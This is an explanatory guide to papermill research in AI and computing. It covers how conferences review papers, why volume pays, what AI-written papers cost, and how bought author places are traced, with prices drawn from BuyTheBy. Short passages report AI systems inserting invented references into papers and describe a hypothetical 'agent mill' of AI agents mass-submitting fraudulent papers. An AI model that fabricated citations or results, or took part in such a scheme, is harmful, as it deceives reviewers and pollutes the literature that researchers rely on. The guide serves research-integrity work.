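# Papermill Research in AI and Computing: How to Recognise It, Measure It and Reduce It

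## What papermill research is and how computing papers are published

Papermill research is research that people produce mainly to add to their publication counts. In AI and computing, the label covers everything from fabricated papers that a business sells, authorship included, to genuine studies by honest people who changed one part of a familiar template, ran the experiment properly and learned almost nothing. People tend to complain about them together because both lengthen CVs and take up reviewers' time. But only selling fabricated papers is fraud, and readers who confuse the two will end up accusing innocent people or excusing guilty ones. Heavy use of AI is a separate matter, since it can speed up both fraud and dull work but can also contribute to excellent work.

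Strictly, a *paper mill* is a business that sells manuscripts, places on author lists, citations or similar products. A *papermill-style paper* is any paper written mainly to add to a publication count, whether or not anyone paid for it or faked anything. A *formulaic paper* is a genuine study made by changing one part of a fixed template, such as the model or the dataset. Researchers also call this "turn the crank" work.

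### Who makes these papers, and what to ask of one

Paper mills are businesses with paying customers, and they have little reason to care about a paper once it is published. Other papers come from programmes and research groups run for volume, such as a course that promises every paying student a publication, or a laboratory whose head expects a submission from each member at every deadline. People in these places usually do run experiments. The largest group of producers is probably ordinary researchers who keep using a recipe that reviewers have accepted, often because a degree or a contract depends on the next paper.

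You can't judge a paper's worth by its producer alone, because a volume programme sometimes produces a good paper and a respected professor sometimes fakes a paper. It works better to ask three questions about the paper itself and answer each separately. Did the work happen as the paper describes it? Does the paper add anything? Did the named authors do the work and check it? The cases below are invented.

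| Case | Did it happen as described? | Does it add anything? | Did the authors do and check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student puts a newer image-recognition network into a published method for spotting diseased leaves, runs it on the same public photographs and truthfully reports a gain of 0.3 percentage points. | Yes | No | Yes |
| A researcher suspects that a popular test set contains wrong answers. AI agents go through all 12,000 items and write the paper, and the researcher checks every error they report. One answer in eleven is wrong, and the ranking of the leading models changes. | Yes | Yes, a lot | Yes |
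| A lecturer pays for third place on a paper about detecting network attacks. Nobody ever ran the experiments in it. | No | No | No |
| A company runs a sound and useful experiment, then sells all four places on the author list. | Yes | Yes | No |
| A well-regarded group has a good idea, runs half the tests and invents the other half on the night of the deadline. | No | The idea may; the invented numbers do not | They wrote it, and they know which numbers are false |
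| A student has an AI agent run a small experiment and write it up, then submits the draft unread. Two of its references do not exist. | Yes | A little | No |

The leaf paper and the lecturer's paper could look much the same, with similar tables and a similar small gain over earlier methods, but the student behind the leaf paper has done nothing wrong. Software that detects AI writing would probably flag most of the text in the test-set paper, although that paper is the most useful of the six.

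In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, the blogger Jessica (2026) reported that an independent analysis had found at least 53 papers with one or more invented references among those accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. An invented reference is good evidence that no author checked the bibliography, though it is poor evidence that the experiments were fake.

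In *A new type of paper mill*, Dolores-Cuenca (2026) warned mathematicians to expect paper mills that sell correct work. A group could train one AI system to pick out important open questions, use others to solve them and another to check the proofs formally, and then sell the finished papers. Buyers would receive false credit, which would distort hiring, promotion and grants. The scheme is hypothetical, but some of the specialists Dolores-Cuenca consulted thought it plausible within a few years. That seems, if anything, a cautious guess, since AI systems already solve open problems in mathematics. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) describes a different danger, the "agent mill", which is a coordinated system of AI agents that generates and submits fraudulent papers, possibly as many in a day as a human-run mill manages in a year. Unlike the scheme Dolores-Cuenca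 describes, the agent mill fills the literature with false results.

### From selling essays to selling research

The trade began with students. According to *Pens for Hire* (Buerger, 2022), small commercial operators were selling essays soon after the First World War, and by the early 1970s the United States had national firms with local franchises and advertisements in college newspapers. One office in Washington charged $1.90 a page for a paper from its files and $3.85 for one written to order. A reporter paid it $38.50 for ten pages of B-minus work. In 1972 the attorney general of New York took four companies to court, alleging that 965 students had paid them $35,416 in three months. The companies answered that they sold the papers only for research and reference, but the customers' order forms made it plain that they meant to submit the papers as their own. The judge did not believe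 the companies and found the business "fraudulent, illegal, and apparently criminal". The fraud lay in the false claim of authorship, regardless of the essay's quality.

In the 1970s, people called these firms "paper mills". Byrne, Park and colleagues (2022) explain in *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* that the firms are now called essay mills, and that "paper mill" now means a business that sells undeclared services for research manuscripts. Byrne and colleagues credit a 2013 report by Hvistendahl with bringing the research trade to international notice. The earliest article that a publisher has retracted over suspected mill involvement, however, dates from 2004, according to Popular Science's *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature*.

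Definitions differ on what has to be wrong with the paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, refers to "manufactured manuscripts" submitted for a fee on a researcher's behalf, or to authorship offered for sale, in a passage quoted in *Scientific misconducts*. In *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills*, members of United2Act, an international group formed to combat the trade, describe covert organisations that supply "low quality or fabricated manuscripts to paying clients". Both definitions require payment but not fabrication, so a mill can sell a poor but genuine study. Concealment also matters. COPE's *Practical steps for managing paper mills* (2022) says that paying for help with a manuscript is not in itself evidence of a mill, and advises authors to declare such help and to avoid firms that guarantee a good review.

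Some specialists find the term too narrow. Reese Richardson, who studies the market in authorship, told Nature that these firms also trade in things like patents and academic awards, and he prefers to call them "businesses operating in the market for reputation manipulation" (Research Information, *Paper mills expose global market for authorship fraud, Nature analysis finds*). The firms also have customers in computing. In *Opening Pandora's box*, Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues (2026) matched 1,720 papers in engineering and computing conference proceedings with titles that sellers had advertised on social media.

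Machine-learning researchers have meanwhile extended the term to complaints about how many papers people publish. In *Algoverse AI Research*, a blogger called pickuma describes an online argument from late 2025 about a programme that pairs paying participants, many of them in high school, with mentors who submit the resulting work mostly to workshops and less selective venues. One person's public profile listed 158 papers with 468 co-authors, and commenters wondered how anybody could contribute meaningfully to so many. The post is decent evidence of how people now use the term, but it is weak evidence about the programme because it relies on a forum thread, and nothing in it shows that anyone invented a result.

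The looser use of "paper mill" has some merit, since an empty paper wastes the same amount of a reviewer's time whether its authors were dishonest or just in a hurry. But it blurs a useful distinction between fraud and weak work. Besançon (2025), in *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"*, a visualization researcher's essay on polluted literature, reserves the term for companies that produce fake papers, and cautions that not all bad practice revolves around them. Calling the source of a weak paper a mill accuses its authors of misconduct, when the right response may be simply to reject the paper or give it no weight. Loose use also weakens the accusation against firms that do sell authorship. Another blog suggests the name *ResearchSlop* for derivative work that poses as a contribution while offering nothing new. That name doesn't allege fraud, but it would be impolite in a review.

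### One paper's route through the system

Suppose two students and their supervisor find a way to shrink a language model so that it runs on a phone. They test it on a *benchmark*, a shared dataset with a scoring rule that lets different groups compare their methods. Their model scores 82. That score means little alone, so they also test a *baseline*, an existing method to compare with their own, and it scores 79. The paper's claim is the three-point difference, and its value depends on the quality of the baseline. If they had picked an old method or set it up carelessly, they could have reported a larger gain without improving anything.

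The authors first post the paper on arXiv, a public archive, as a *preprint*, a paper that readers can find and cite before, or without, any peer review. ArXiv's moderators check whether a submission belongs there but do not peer-review it.

Large machine-learning conferences set fixed submission deadlines, so thousands of papers arrive together. NeurIPS 2026 received around 40,000, about twice the previous year's number, according to Raffel's *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*. NeurIPS (2026) requires every author to have a profile on OpenReview, the website that handles the reviewing, with current affiliations and a full list of publications. The organisers use the profiles to keep authors away from reviewers with a conflict of interest, and an out-of-date profile can be enough for a *desk rejection*, which is a rejection before the paper reaches any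 reviewer. The *Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* for AISTATS, a smaller conference on AI and statistics, mention more familiar grounds, such as unacceptable formatting and dual submission, which means sending the same paper to two venues at once.

If the phone paper survives, it goes to reviewers, who are mostly other researchers working unpaid. At NeurIPS, reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read, and the bids help decide who reviews each paper. Friends could use this to bid for one another's work, so there are rules against collusion. Reviewers then check that they have no conflict of interest and know the subject well enough. Review is *double-blind*, meaning that neither side is told the other's names. The preprint weakens this, because a reviewer who searches for the title will find the authors' names on arXiv.

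The reviewers write reports and give scores, and the authors reply. An *area chair*, a senior reviewer who oversees a group of submissions, chases late reports, runs the discussion and recommends acceptance or rejection. AISTATS asks its area chairs to weigh the reviews, the authors' replies and the discussion, and to use their own understanding of the paper, so the recommendation should be more than an average of the scores. The conference's programme chairs make the final decision.

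If they reject it, the authors may send the paper to the next conference, which will usually find new reviewers and start again. This gives a weak paper another chance to be accepted by luck, but the delay can hurt a good one. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) argues that AI research now dates so quickly that a first rejection often leaves too little novelty for a later acceptance. It also points to the rejection of Mamba, a language model design that later became well known, so a rejection is only modest evidence against a paper.

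Most of this process is meant to judge whether a paper adds anything. Reviewers generally trust that the experiments happened and, as Popular Science notes, do not usually look for signs of fraud. Peer review also does not establish who did the work. Dolores-Cuenca points out that journals have no step to check whether the person submitting a paper bought it, or even knows what is in it, and the conference process just described has none either.

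### Why conferences count, and what a workshop is

In most sciences, researchers give talks at conferences, but the journal articles that follow are what count. In computing, rigorously reviewed conferences are the main place of publication, often accept fewer than 20% of submissions, and rank equal to or above journals, according to the Computing Research Association's *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (2025). The association, which represents North American computing departments, took much the same position in its 1999 memo on promotion and tenure, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, which warned that counting journal papers against a threshold misses significant evidence of accomplishment. The usual explanation for the field's reliance on conferences is that they give a decision within months and on a known date, while a journal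 may take a year or more. As a result, "NeurIPS" on a computing CV can count for as much as a leading journal does in other fields, which creates an incentive to imitate it.

The imitation need not involve a lie, because the same conference name covers both the *main track* and the *workshops*. The main track is selective, and its papers go into the permanent proceedings. Workshops are smaller meetings on single topics, each with its own organisers and a lighter review. Many keep no formal proceedings, so that authors can show early work there and submit a fuller version to a main track later. This is a good use of a workshop, and a workshop paper should not count against anyone. But when a CV lists one as "NeurIPS 2025", a reader outside the field may take it for a main-track paper. The title page or the conference's website will normally show which it was.

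### What happens after acceptance

Acceptance means that a few people read the paper and found it convincing. Other researchers find out afterwards whether the result is right, in two ways that are easy to confuse (some older computing papers swap their names).

A result is *reproducible* if the same data and code give the same result. If another laboratory downloads and runs the phone team's files and also gets 82, this shows that the number came from the procedure in the paper. A result is *replicable* if a new study agrees with it. For example, a third laboratory might write its own version of the method, collect new questions of the same kind, and find that the shrunken model still beats the baseline by about three points. Replication is the harder test. If some of the benchmark's questions had slipped into the model's training data, rerunning the team's files would give the same inflated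 82, and only the new questions would reveal the problem.

When a published paper turns out to be unreliable, the publisher can issue a *retraction*, a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on it. A retraction does not by itself imply fraud, since honest authors also retract papers after finding a serious mistake. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argues that these conferences have no robust process for correcting the flawed papers they accept, and proposes a dedicated track for doing so. Jessica describes how computer scientists disagreed about whether a conference should retract papers with invented references, like those at NeurIPS, or let the authors correct them.

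## Why producing many weak papers pays

A paper starts to benefit its authors when a conference accepts it, usually long before anyone tries to reproduce the result. The committees and officials who hand out the benefits often lack the time or expertise to read the work, but they can count papers quickly.

### Who counts papers, and what a count buys

According to *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* (Shaw, Maher and Webster, 2026), a new PhD in software engineering needs "10 good papers" to get a good academic interview, and industrial employers expect much the same. This is the impression of three experienced people, not a measurement, but they also cite a survey of the field in which more than 18% of 280 respondents had their names on over 20 papers in three years.

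Shaw and colleagues describe a loop in which university rankings lead universities to count publications in selective venues when deciding promotions, so academics submit more papers. The extra reviewing leaves everyone less time to judge each other's work, so they count publications instead.

The role of papers in doctoral admissions is harder to document, because programmes seldom publish a minimum number. If employers want ten papers from a finishing student, supervisors have a reason to prefer applicants who already have one or two, but this is an inference.

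Many South African universities require their postdoctoral researchers to produce two publications a year, according to *A national study of postdoctoral research fellows in South Africa* (2025). Postdocs in the country published 30 articles in accredited journals in 2005 and 5,455 in 2022. Much of that rise probably reflects a growing number of postdocs, so it is weak evidence of the requirement's effect.

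Governments have paid for papers directly. *Cultural Differences and Perverse Incentives in Science Create a Bad Mix* (2025), a study of computing conferences, describes cash rewards in China for publishing in certain venues, and reports that a South Korean researcher could once earn up to $17,000 for one paper in a journal like Nature or Science. Weak papers are hard to publish in such journals, so the incentive to produce them is stronger where any indexed journal counts. Ukrainian universities wanted to climb the international rankings, so from 2013 the education ministry added international publications, including those indexed in Scopus and Web of Science, to its requirements. Teams applying for ministry grants must also report citation totals for the leader and five main participants. *Funding, authorship patterns and citation impact of articles funded by Ukrainian agencies* (2025)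 cites earlier studies which found that Ukrainian scholars published more Scopus-indexed articles as a result.

Papers can also help researchers gain residence in the United States. The EB-1A visa is for people of "extraordinary ability", and an applicant can qualify with one major international award, such as the Nobel prize, the standard example in the Ninth Circuit's *Kazarian v. USCIS* (2009). Everyone else must supply at least three of ten types of evidence. The regulation, *8 CFR 204.5*, lists authorship of scholarly articles as one type and sets no standard for their content. Published presentations at recognised conferences also qualify, according to Bloomberg Law's *USCIS EB-1A Evidence Requirement Updates*. This matters a good deal in computing, where much research is published at conferences.

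Quarterly petitions for this visa tripled from about 2,500 in late 2021 to nearly 7,500 in spring 2025, as CBS News reports in *Demand for high-achiever visas fuels a pay-to-play industry*. A market in credentials has grown with them, and one offer was for fourth authorship of a computing paper at $500. A former immigration official told CBS News that the vast majority of applicants are honest. Once an applicant has met three criteria, officers are also supposed to make a "final merits" judgement of the whole record. But *Federal Court Relies on Loper Bright to Overturn EB-1 Denial*, on Cyrus Mehta's blog, reports that a district court in Nebraska recently set aside a refusal that rested on this step, for an applicant who had met five criteria. If other courts agree, the number of criteria met will matter more.

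### A quick paper against a careful one

Suppose, for illustration, that a careful paper takes 12 months and has a 60% chance of acceptance, while a quick one takes a month and has a 15% chance. In a year the careful author can expect 0.6 acceptances and the quick author 12 × 0.15 = 1.8, three times as many. The quick author also has only a 14% chance (0.85¹²) of ending the year with no acceptances, compared with 40% for the careful author.

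If six people work the quick way and list one another on every paper, they can expect 10.8 accepted papers between them. Each paper appears on six CVs, which makes 64.8 CV entries. Under *full counting*, every author gets credit for a whole paper, while under *fractional counting*, each of k authors gets 1/k of the credit.

| Way of working | Accepted papers a year | Credit per person, full counting | Credit per person, fractional counting |
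|---|---|---|---|
| One careful author | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| One quick author | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Six careful authors, all listed on everything | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Six quick authors, all listed on everything | 10.8 | 10.8 | 1.8 |

With full counting, each member of the quick group looks 18 times as productive as the careful author working alone. Fractional counting removes the factor of six that comes from listing one another as authors, but leaves the factor of three that comes from working faster. It is therefore a decent defence against padded author lists but does not discourage weak papers.

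Fractional credit can also penalise honest collaboration. Suppose the six really do help one another, and each spends a tenth of a month on every paper a colleague writes. Each person then finishes eight papers of their own a year instead of twelve, and the group can expect 7.2 acceptances. Each person's fractional credit is 1.2, instead of the 1.8 they would have earned working alone, even if the help made the papers better.

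The result depends most on the assumption that CV readers count all accepted papers equally. The careful author comes out ahead if a careful paper counts for more than three quick ones. Reformers have long proposed that committees read only a few papers chosen by the candidate, in which case they may never see the quick author's other papers. The quick author's acceptance rate matters less than one might expect, since the quick author stays ahead until it falls below 5%, compared with 60% for the careful author. The calculation also assumes that the quick author never runs out of ideas and that about eleven bad submissions a year don't harm their reputation. Double-blind review makes the second assumption fairly realistic.

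Resubmission increases the quick author's advantage. If both authors send each rejected paper to one more conference, with the same odds, the careful author's expected total rises from 0.6 to 0.84 and the quick author's from 1.8 to 3.33. A second attempt helps proportionally more when the first was likely to fail. Chance also plays a real part in review decisions.

### How unreliable methods spread without anyone intending it

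The quick author in this example works quickly by choice, but Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, showed that a field can come to produce many weak papers even if nobody chooses to work that way. They simulated 100 laboratories testing hypotheses. One in ten new hypotheses was true, and the laboratories published every positive result on a new hypothesis but no negative ones.

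Each laboratory has three characteristics. *Power*, W, is the chance that it detects a true hypothesis, and starts at 0.8. *Effort*, e, covers everything a laboratory does to avoid reaching false conclusions. It runs from 1 to 100 and starts at 75. The *replication rate* is the share of its studies that repeat published work. More effort lowers the false-positive rate, which is W / (1 + (1 − W)e), but it also lowers the chance of starting a study in any time step, which is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e). For laboratories that test only new hypotheses, these formulas give the following results.

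| Effort | Chance of starting a study per step | False-positive rate | Publishable results per 100 steps | Share of those that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.625 | 5% | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.765 | 20% | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

A laboratory that cuts its effort from 75 to 15 works only about a fifth faster but publishes two and a half times as much. Most of the increase comes from false positives, which are as publishable as true positives.

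At the end of each step, the program draws ten laboratories at random and removes the oldest of them. It then draws ten more, picks the one with the highest accumulated reward from publishing, and creates a new laboratory that inherits its characteristics with occasional small random changes. This represents successful groups training students who then found their own groups. No laboratory in the model decides to cut corners, but when Smaldino and McElreath held power fixed and let effort vary, effort fell over the million steps of each run and false discoveries rose.

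They then tried to stop the decline with replication, making replications easy to publish and penalising a laboratory by 100 times the value of the original paper if its result failed to replicate. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, only more slowly. Careful laboratories could do better on average under these rules, but selection favours the highest scorers, which were careless laboratories that happened not to get caught.

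*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the model from its written description, with the original authors joining only later, and reproduced four of its five figures of simulation results. The fifth depended on a coding error that made laboratories ignore their own evolved replication rate. In the corrected version, replication rises to nearly 100% of studies for a while, because sloppy replications are an easy way to publish, and then falls again as effort drops. In their *Correction to* the original article, Smaldino and McElreath (2023) confirmed the error and kept their conclusions. The result also holds when selection is less severe. *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, a follow-up model, let any laboratory reproduce in proportion to its publications and found similar but slightly milder results.

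This is good evidence that the mechanism works as described, but much weaker evidence that it has operated in any particular field. Smaldino and McElreath also looked at 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioural sciences, and found that average power to detect small effects was only 0.24 and had not improved in six decades. That fits their account, but it doesn't show a decline, and none of the data come from computing. They acknowledge that they did not run a full sensitivity analysis, that the model values all new results equally, and that real careers depend on more than output. Their conclusion holds only if negative results are harder to publish, less effort means more papers, or both. Both conditions seem likely in machine learning, where the nearest equivalent of a false positive is a gain over a baseline that vanishes when someone sets the baseline up properly.

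The model does not cover formulaic papers whose small results are true. A remark by Vincent Larivière, a specialist in scholarly publishing, is more relevant to these papers. He told Dzieza (2026), in *AI research papers are getting better, and it's a big problem*, that counting papers has drawn research towards small, tractable problems that are sure to yield something publishable.

### What a machine-made paper costs

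Several AI systems now take a topic or a problem, run experiments and write the whole paper. *Prompt-to-Paper* (2026) reports that a bioinformatics manuscript cost 31 cents and took between 101 and 190 minutes. *NanoResearch* (2026) compares three systems that cost between $1.43 and $6.04 per topic, including rented computing time. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that an early, template-based version of The AI Scientist cost about $10–15 a paper.

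Papers produced at these prices are not very good. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave two AI reviewers three papers by AI Scientist-v2, the $6.04 system in that comparison, and neither reviewer accepted any of them.

More expensive systems do better. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a system for 417 hours, and it produced 166 papers on AI for about $186,000, or one every two and a half hours at about $1,120 each. Volunteer researchers reviewed 140 of them, and 16 reached the score that the conference ICLR treats as the threshold for acceptance. But 14 of those 16 had only one reviewer, and only two of the 95 papers with two or more reviews passed. A paper good enough to accept therefore cost between about $9,800 and $53,000, depending on which of these pass rates is used. Reviewers also flagged integrity problems, a category that includes invented citations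 and unverifiable results, in 39 papers.

Nam and colleagues spent more on each attempt, about $3,765 and two to three days. They gave ScientistTwo 107 problems taken from papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences, and it beat the published method on 86 of them, with a median gain of 7.7%. Nine experienced reviewers compared 33 of the resulting papers with accepted papers written by people and rated the two groups equal overall. The system follows a fixed procedure of finding a published method's weaknesses, fixing them and improving on its results. Nam and colleagues concede that it mostly refines existing methods, but a machine can now do this kind of incremental research about as well as many accepted authors.

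Revising a paper is also cheap. *AppliedScientist* (2026) puts a paper through five rounds of AI review, with new experiments, for about $65 and in about nine hours. This makes it easier to resubmit a rejected paper to another conference.

The quick author's main constraint is money rather than time. Spending one working day on each machine-made paper, they could submit about 230 a year. Even if only 2 in 95 were accepted, they would have nearly five acceptances, eight times the careful author's 0.6. But at $1,120 each, the year's papers would cost over $250,000. Few individuals would pay that, but the price of running a model of given ability has dropped quickly. *The second half of harness design* (2026) gives the example of GPT-3.5-level models, whose price fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process) in under two years.

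The time and money needed to check whether a result is true have not fallen as much as those needed to produce a paper. *The second half of harness design* cites a project to replicate experiments in cancer biology that spent an average of $52,574 and 197 weeks on each paper it replicated. Results in computing should be easier to check, because rerunning code costs far less than repeating laboratory work. Still, most of the checking is left to reviewers and readers rather than the author who produced the paper.

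### What acceptance still tells the reader of a CV

If weak papers become easy enough to produce, an acceptance may stop being worth much to anybody. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) models when that happens. In the model, authors divide their effort between substance (the work that determines what a paper establishes) and presentation. The paper compares how much effort authors put into substance when they submit to a journal, where people judge significance, and when they submit to a platform where AI only checks that papers are valid. A conference with human reviewers has much the same role as the journal.

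In the simplest version, the journal does better only if

t < κ / ρ

where t is the weight reviewers give to presentation relative to substance, κ is the cost of presentation, and ρ measures how far polishing a paper takes time from substantive work. When writing tools lower κ, the limit on t falls too. Reviewers who are mildly impressed by good prose do little harm while good prose is expensive. Once it is cheap, the same reviewers can draw authors' effort away from substance without having changed their habits at all.

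Bichler and Gopal show that sensible reviewers may give polish more weight when it becomes easier to produce, because among honest authors the more capable ones produce more of both substance and polish, so polish remains a clue. In one of their examples, presentation takes a fifth less effort, the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the weight reviewers give to polish rises from 0.28 to 0.46. The journal goes from getting more substantive work out of authors than the platform (0.862 units against 0.816) to getting less (0.754 against 0.769). They say that such a reversal needs rather special conditions. They conclude more firmly that a commitment to disregard presentation becomes more valuable as presentation gets easier, although it makes reviewers somewhat less accurate in picking good papers.

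If well-written weak papers are common enough, and more polished than the average genuine paper, reviewers should start to count polish against a paper. Something like this may already be happening. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) describes research led by Mathijs De Vaan of the University of California, Berkeley. In papers that people wrote unaided, poor writing tended to go with poor research, but in papers written with language models, polished and complex prose often went with work that was not accepted.

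The last part of the model concerns credibility, meaning the share of accepted papers that are genuine contributions. Good authors submit to a journal partly because its acceptances are credible, and their papers help keep them credible. Weak papers lengthen the queue and lower this share, so some good authors leave, which lowers it further. In one numerical example, genuine submissions fall from 0.97 to 0.73 (in the model's units) as the load of weak papers rises from 0.1 to 0.4. At a load of about 0.68 they are still at 0.29, but with slightly more they collapse to zero, and the journal does not recover when the load falls again.

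That example makes the harsh assumption that reviewers accept weak papers as often as good ones, and the collapse would not happen if they never accepted weak papers. Authors in the model also have only one alternative to the journal, whereas a real author could move to a rival conference. Nobody has tested the tipping point against data. The model does explain well why fraud detection cannot solve the whole problem. Many of its weak papers are valid but insignificant, like the formulaic papers discussed here, so a validity check would pass all of them.

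### Good researchers get cheaper papers too

The objection that AI also saves time for people with something worth saying is largely right. In Bichler and Gopal's model, authors do more substantive work when coding, data work and drafting take less effort. They do less when polishing becomes easier, but only while it still takes time they could spend on substance. If polishing is fully automated, this loss disappears. Better language also helps good work get a fair hearing. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which economists rated working papers more highly after language editing, and authors who find English difficult presumably gain most.

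The gain has a limit because somebody still has to think of a good question and work out what the answer means, and the time this takes is fixed in the model. Suppose the careful author spends four of the 12 months on this and eight on execution. If AI cuts the eight to two, a careful paper takes six months and the author can expect 1.2 acceptances a year instead of 0.6. Even if execution took no time, the figure could not exceed 1.8. The quick author spends almost no time on the question, so the same tools might cut the time per paper from a month to a week, which gives about 48 papers and 7.2 acceptances a year. Both authors are better off, and the careful one may well produce twice as much good research. But an employer who only counts accepted papers would now see the quick author ahead by six to one instead of three to one.

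## Checking whether a paper was bought or fabricated

Researchers can buy an author's place on somebody else's paper. Sellers advertise these places openly, and an advertisement that matches a paper is the best evidence an outsider is likely to find that the paper was for sale. Strange wording and non-existent references are easier to spot but are weaker evidence.

### The market in author places

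Abalkina and colleagues collected more than 4,000 papermill offers from over 200 social media channels. They then looked for the advertised titles in the proceedings of conferences branded by the IEEE, a large engineering society and publisher, combining partly automated matching with human judgement. By April 2026 they had found 1,720 papers in 286 proceedings. At the worst-affected conference, these made up 23.51% of all papers. The study's press release, as quoted in For Better Science's *Schneider Shorts of 1 May 2026* (2026), calls the conferences lower-prestige and mentions 139 similar papers in proceedings from other publishers.

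The count has since gone up. *Scientific credibility and IEEE* reports that when Science covered the study in August 2026, the totals were 4,407 advertised titles and more than 2,000 published papers. The exact number of published papers was 2,062, which replaces the earlier count of 1,720. IEEE had retracted only 66 of them by then.

At the end of October, IEEE retracted another 1,417 papers. 王 (2026) reports in *创纪录的撤稿* ("A record retraction") that this brought the total to 1,622 of the 2,062, and that research-integrity specialists consider it the largest single batch any academic publisher has retracted. IEEE says in its notices only that the papers may have been sold, and an advertisement can show little more than that.

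IEEE said the affected papers made up less than 0.06% of its conference output over six years, according to Research Information's *IEEE retracts approximately 1,400 papers following integrity review*. This is reassuring about IEEE as a whole, but the papers are heavily concentrated. 李 (2026) reports in *数百条通过广告购买的论文最终刊发* ("Hundreds of papers bought through advertisements were eventually published") that they made up more than a tenth of everything published at the IEEE conferences with at least 25 of them, and more than a fifth at three conferences.

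Local organisations run many of these conferences under contract. IEEE can audit their peer review but, as 李 reports, usually does so only after a problem arises. Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, spoke to a researcher who had submitted a paper to an IEEE-sponsored conference at his own university. He learned that two colleagues would review it, and when he reported the conflict of interest, the chair told him this was standard procedure. He is a single anonymous source, but such reviewing would make a seller's job easier.

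*BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collects 18,710 advertisements from seven businesses, with 51,812 dated prices, including prices for authorship places on academic articles. The researchers exported messages from three sellers' Telegram channels and saved copies of the other four sellers' websites.

| Place on the author list | Median price | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $788 | $57 | $5,631 |
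| Second | $676 | $54 | $5,068 |
| Third | $570 | $48 | $4,505 |
| Fourth | $560 | $42 | $3,379 |
| Fifth | $420 | $36 | $1,800 |

These are asking prices, and what buyers paid is unknown. The sample isn't representative, because Richardson and colleagues chose sellers whose advertisements were public and easy to process. One Russian firm supplied nearly half of the priced places, so the medians depend heavily on that firm's prices.

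Places on IEEE conference papers cost much less. Times Higher Education's *Price of a scientific article?* (2026) gives $60 to $140 for the first-author place from Indian sellers, and prices in Abalkina's wider collection run from $43 to $400. One Facebook advertisement, for a paper on managing soil fertility with online technology, offered first place for about $87 and fifth for $64. Six places at similar prices would bring in a little over $400. Since software can now produce a manuscript for a few dollars, the seller probably spends most on finding customers and getting the paper accepted.

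Customers could now generate a paper cheaply with AI, but Richardson told Times Higher Education that this has not reduced demand for papermills. Jobs and funding are scarce, and people who buy papers seldom face serious consequences. Buyers are also paying for publication, while a chatbot supplies only the manuscript.

### Search for the title

The quickest check is to search online for the title in quotation marks, then for only its most distinctive words, because sellers sometimes protect their customers by rewording a paper after advertising it. The BuyTheBy dataset is also free to download and search. It is best to ignore the journal or conference named in an advertisement, because the paper often appears elsewhere. Many sellers name no venue.

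Before the IEEE study, *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021) used this method to find 434 published papers from the titles in 1,009 offers by a Russian mill. Some of the titles were in Russian and had to be translated first. Nature's journalists found proportionally fewer matches in a sample from BuyTheBy. Research Information reports that the sample had more than 600 advertisements for around 400 articles, and that the journalists found 53 published papers with matching titles.

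Finding no advertisement for a paper is weak evidence that it is genuine, because many sellers delete their posts after a few weeks or months, and BuyTheBy leaves out image and video advertisements.

An advertisement for a paper is strong evidence that it was bought, provided that the advertisement is older than the paper and any preprint of it. The dates matter because sellers often copy the titles of other people's published work. When the Russian firm in BuyTheBy noticed that researchers were watching its website, it added 17,763 fake contracts with titles adapted from published articles. Richardson and colleagues could identify these because they had a price of zero and no working purchase button, but someone who only searched for a title might have accused an innocent author.

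Even a good match does not show who paid or whether the experiments happened. One author may have written the paper and sold the other places, and another may have joined in good faith without knowing about the sale. The company in the earlier example ran a sound experiment and sold all four author places, so its paper would fail this check even though the results are correct.

### Look at who the authors are

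People who write a paper together usually have some connection, such as a shared laboratory, a former supervisor or an earlier paper, but people who bought their places on the author list may have none. *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (2024) uses this difference to detect papermill papers, on the grounds that a mill has to fabricate a network of co-authors as well as a text.

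The IEEE papers fit this pattern. They tend to have many different affiliations relative to the number of authors, and they most often have exactly six authors. At some IEEE conferences, up to 73% of all papers have six. Abalkina suspects that IEEE's web pages have an unstated limit on author names, and that nobody wants to pay for seventh place as a result. Six authors is ordinary for a single paper and is suspicious only when most papers at a conference have six.

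One way to check a single paper is to look up its authors' earlier work. Suppose a paper on detecting tumours in lung scans has five authors at five universities in four countries. No two of them have published together before, and their previous papers are about marketing, concrete, crop irrigation, network routing and school management. It is hard to see how this group met or who did the medical part. But a genuine first collaboration between a radiologist and a computer scientist also looks odd when judged by their publication records, and computing researchers often meet online.

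More than 90% of the matched IEEE papers have at least one author in India, where many mills operate and where students and staff often need publications to graduate or be promoted. This is not a reason to suspect Indian authors, since hardly any of the papers they publish are on the list. Abalkina and colleagues searched channels that sold places at IEEE conferences, so their figures cannot be used to compare how common the practice is in different countries. The firms in BuyTheBy also have customers across Eastern Europe, Central Asia and the Middle East.

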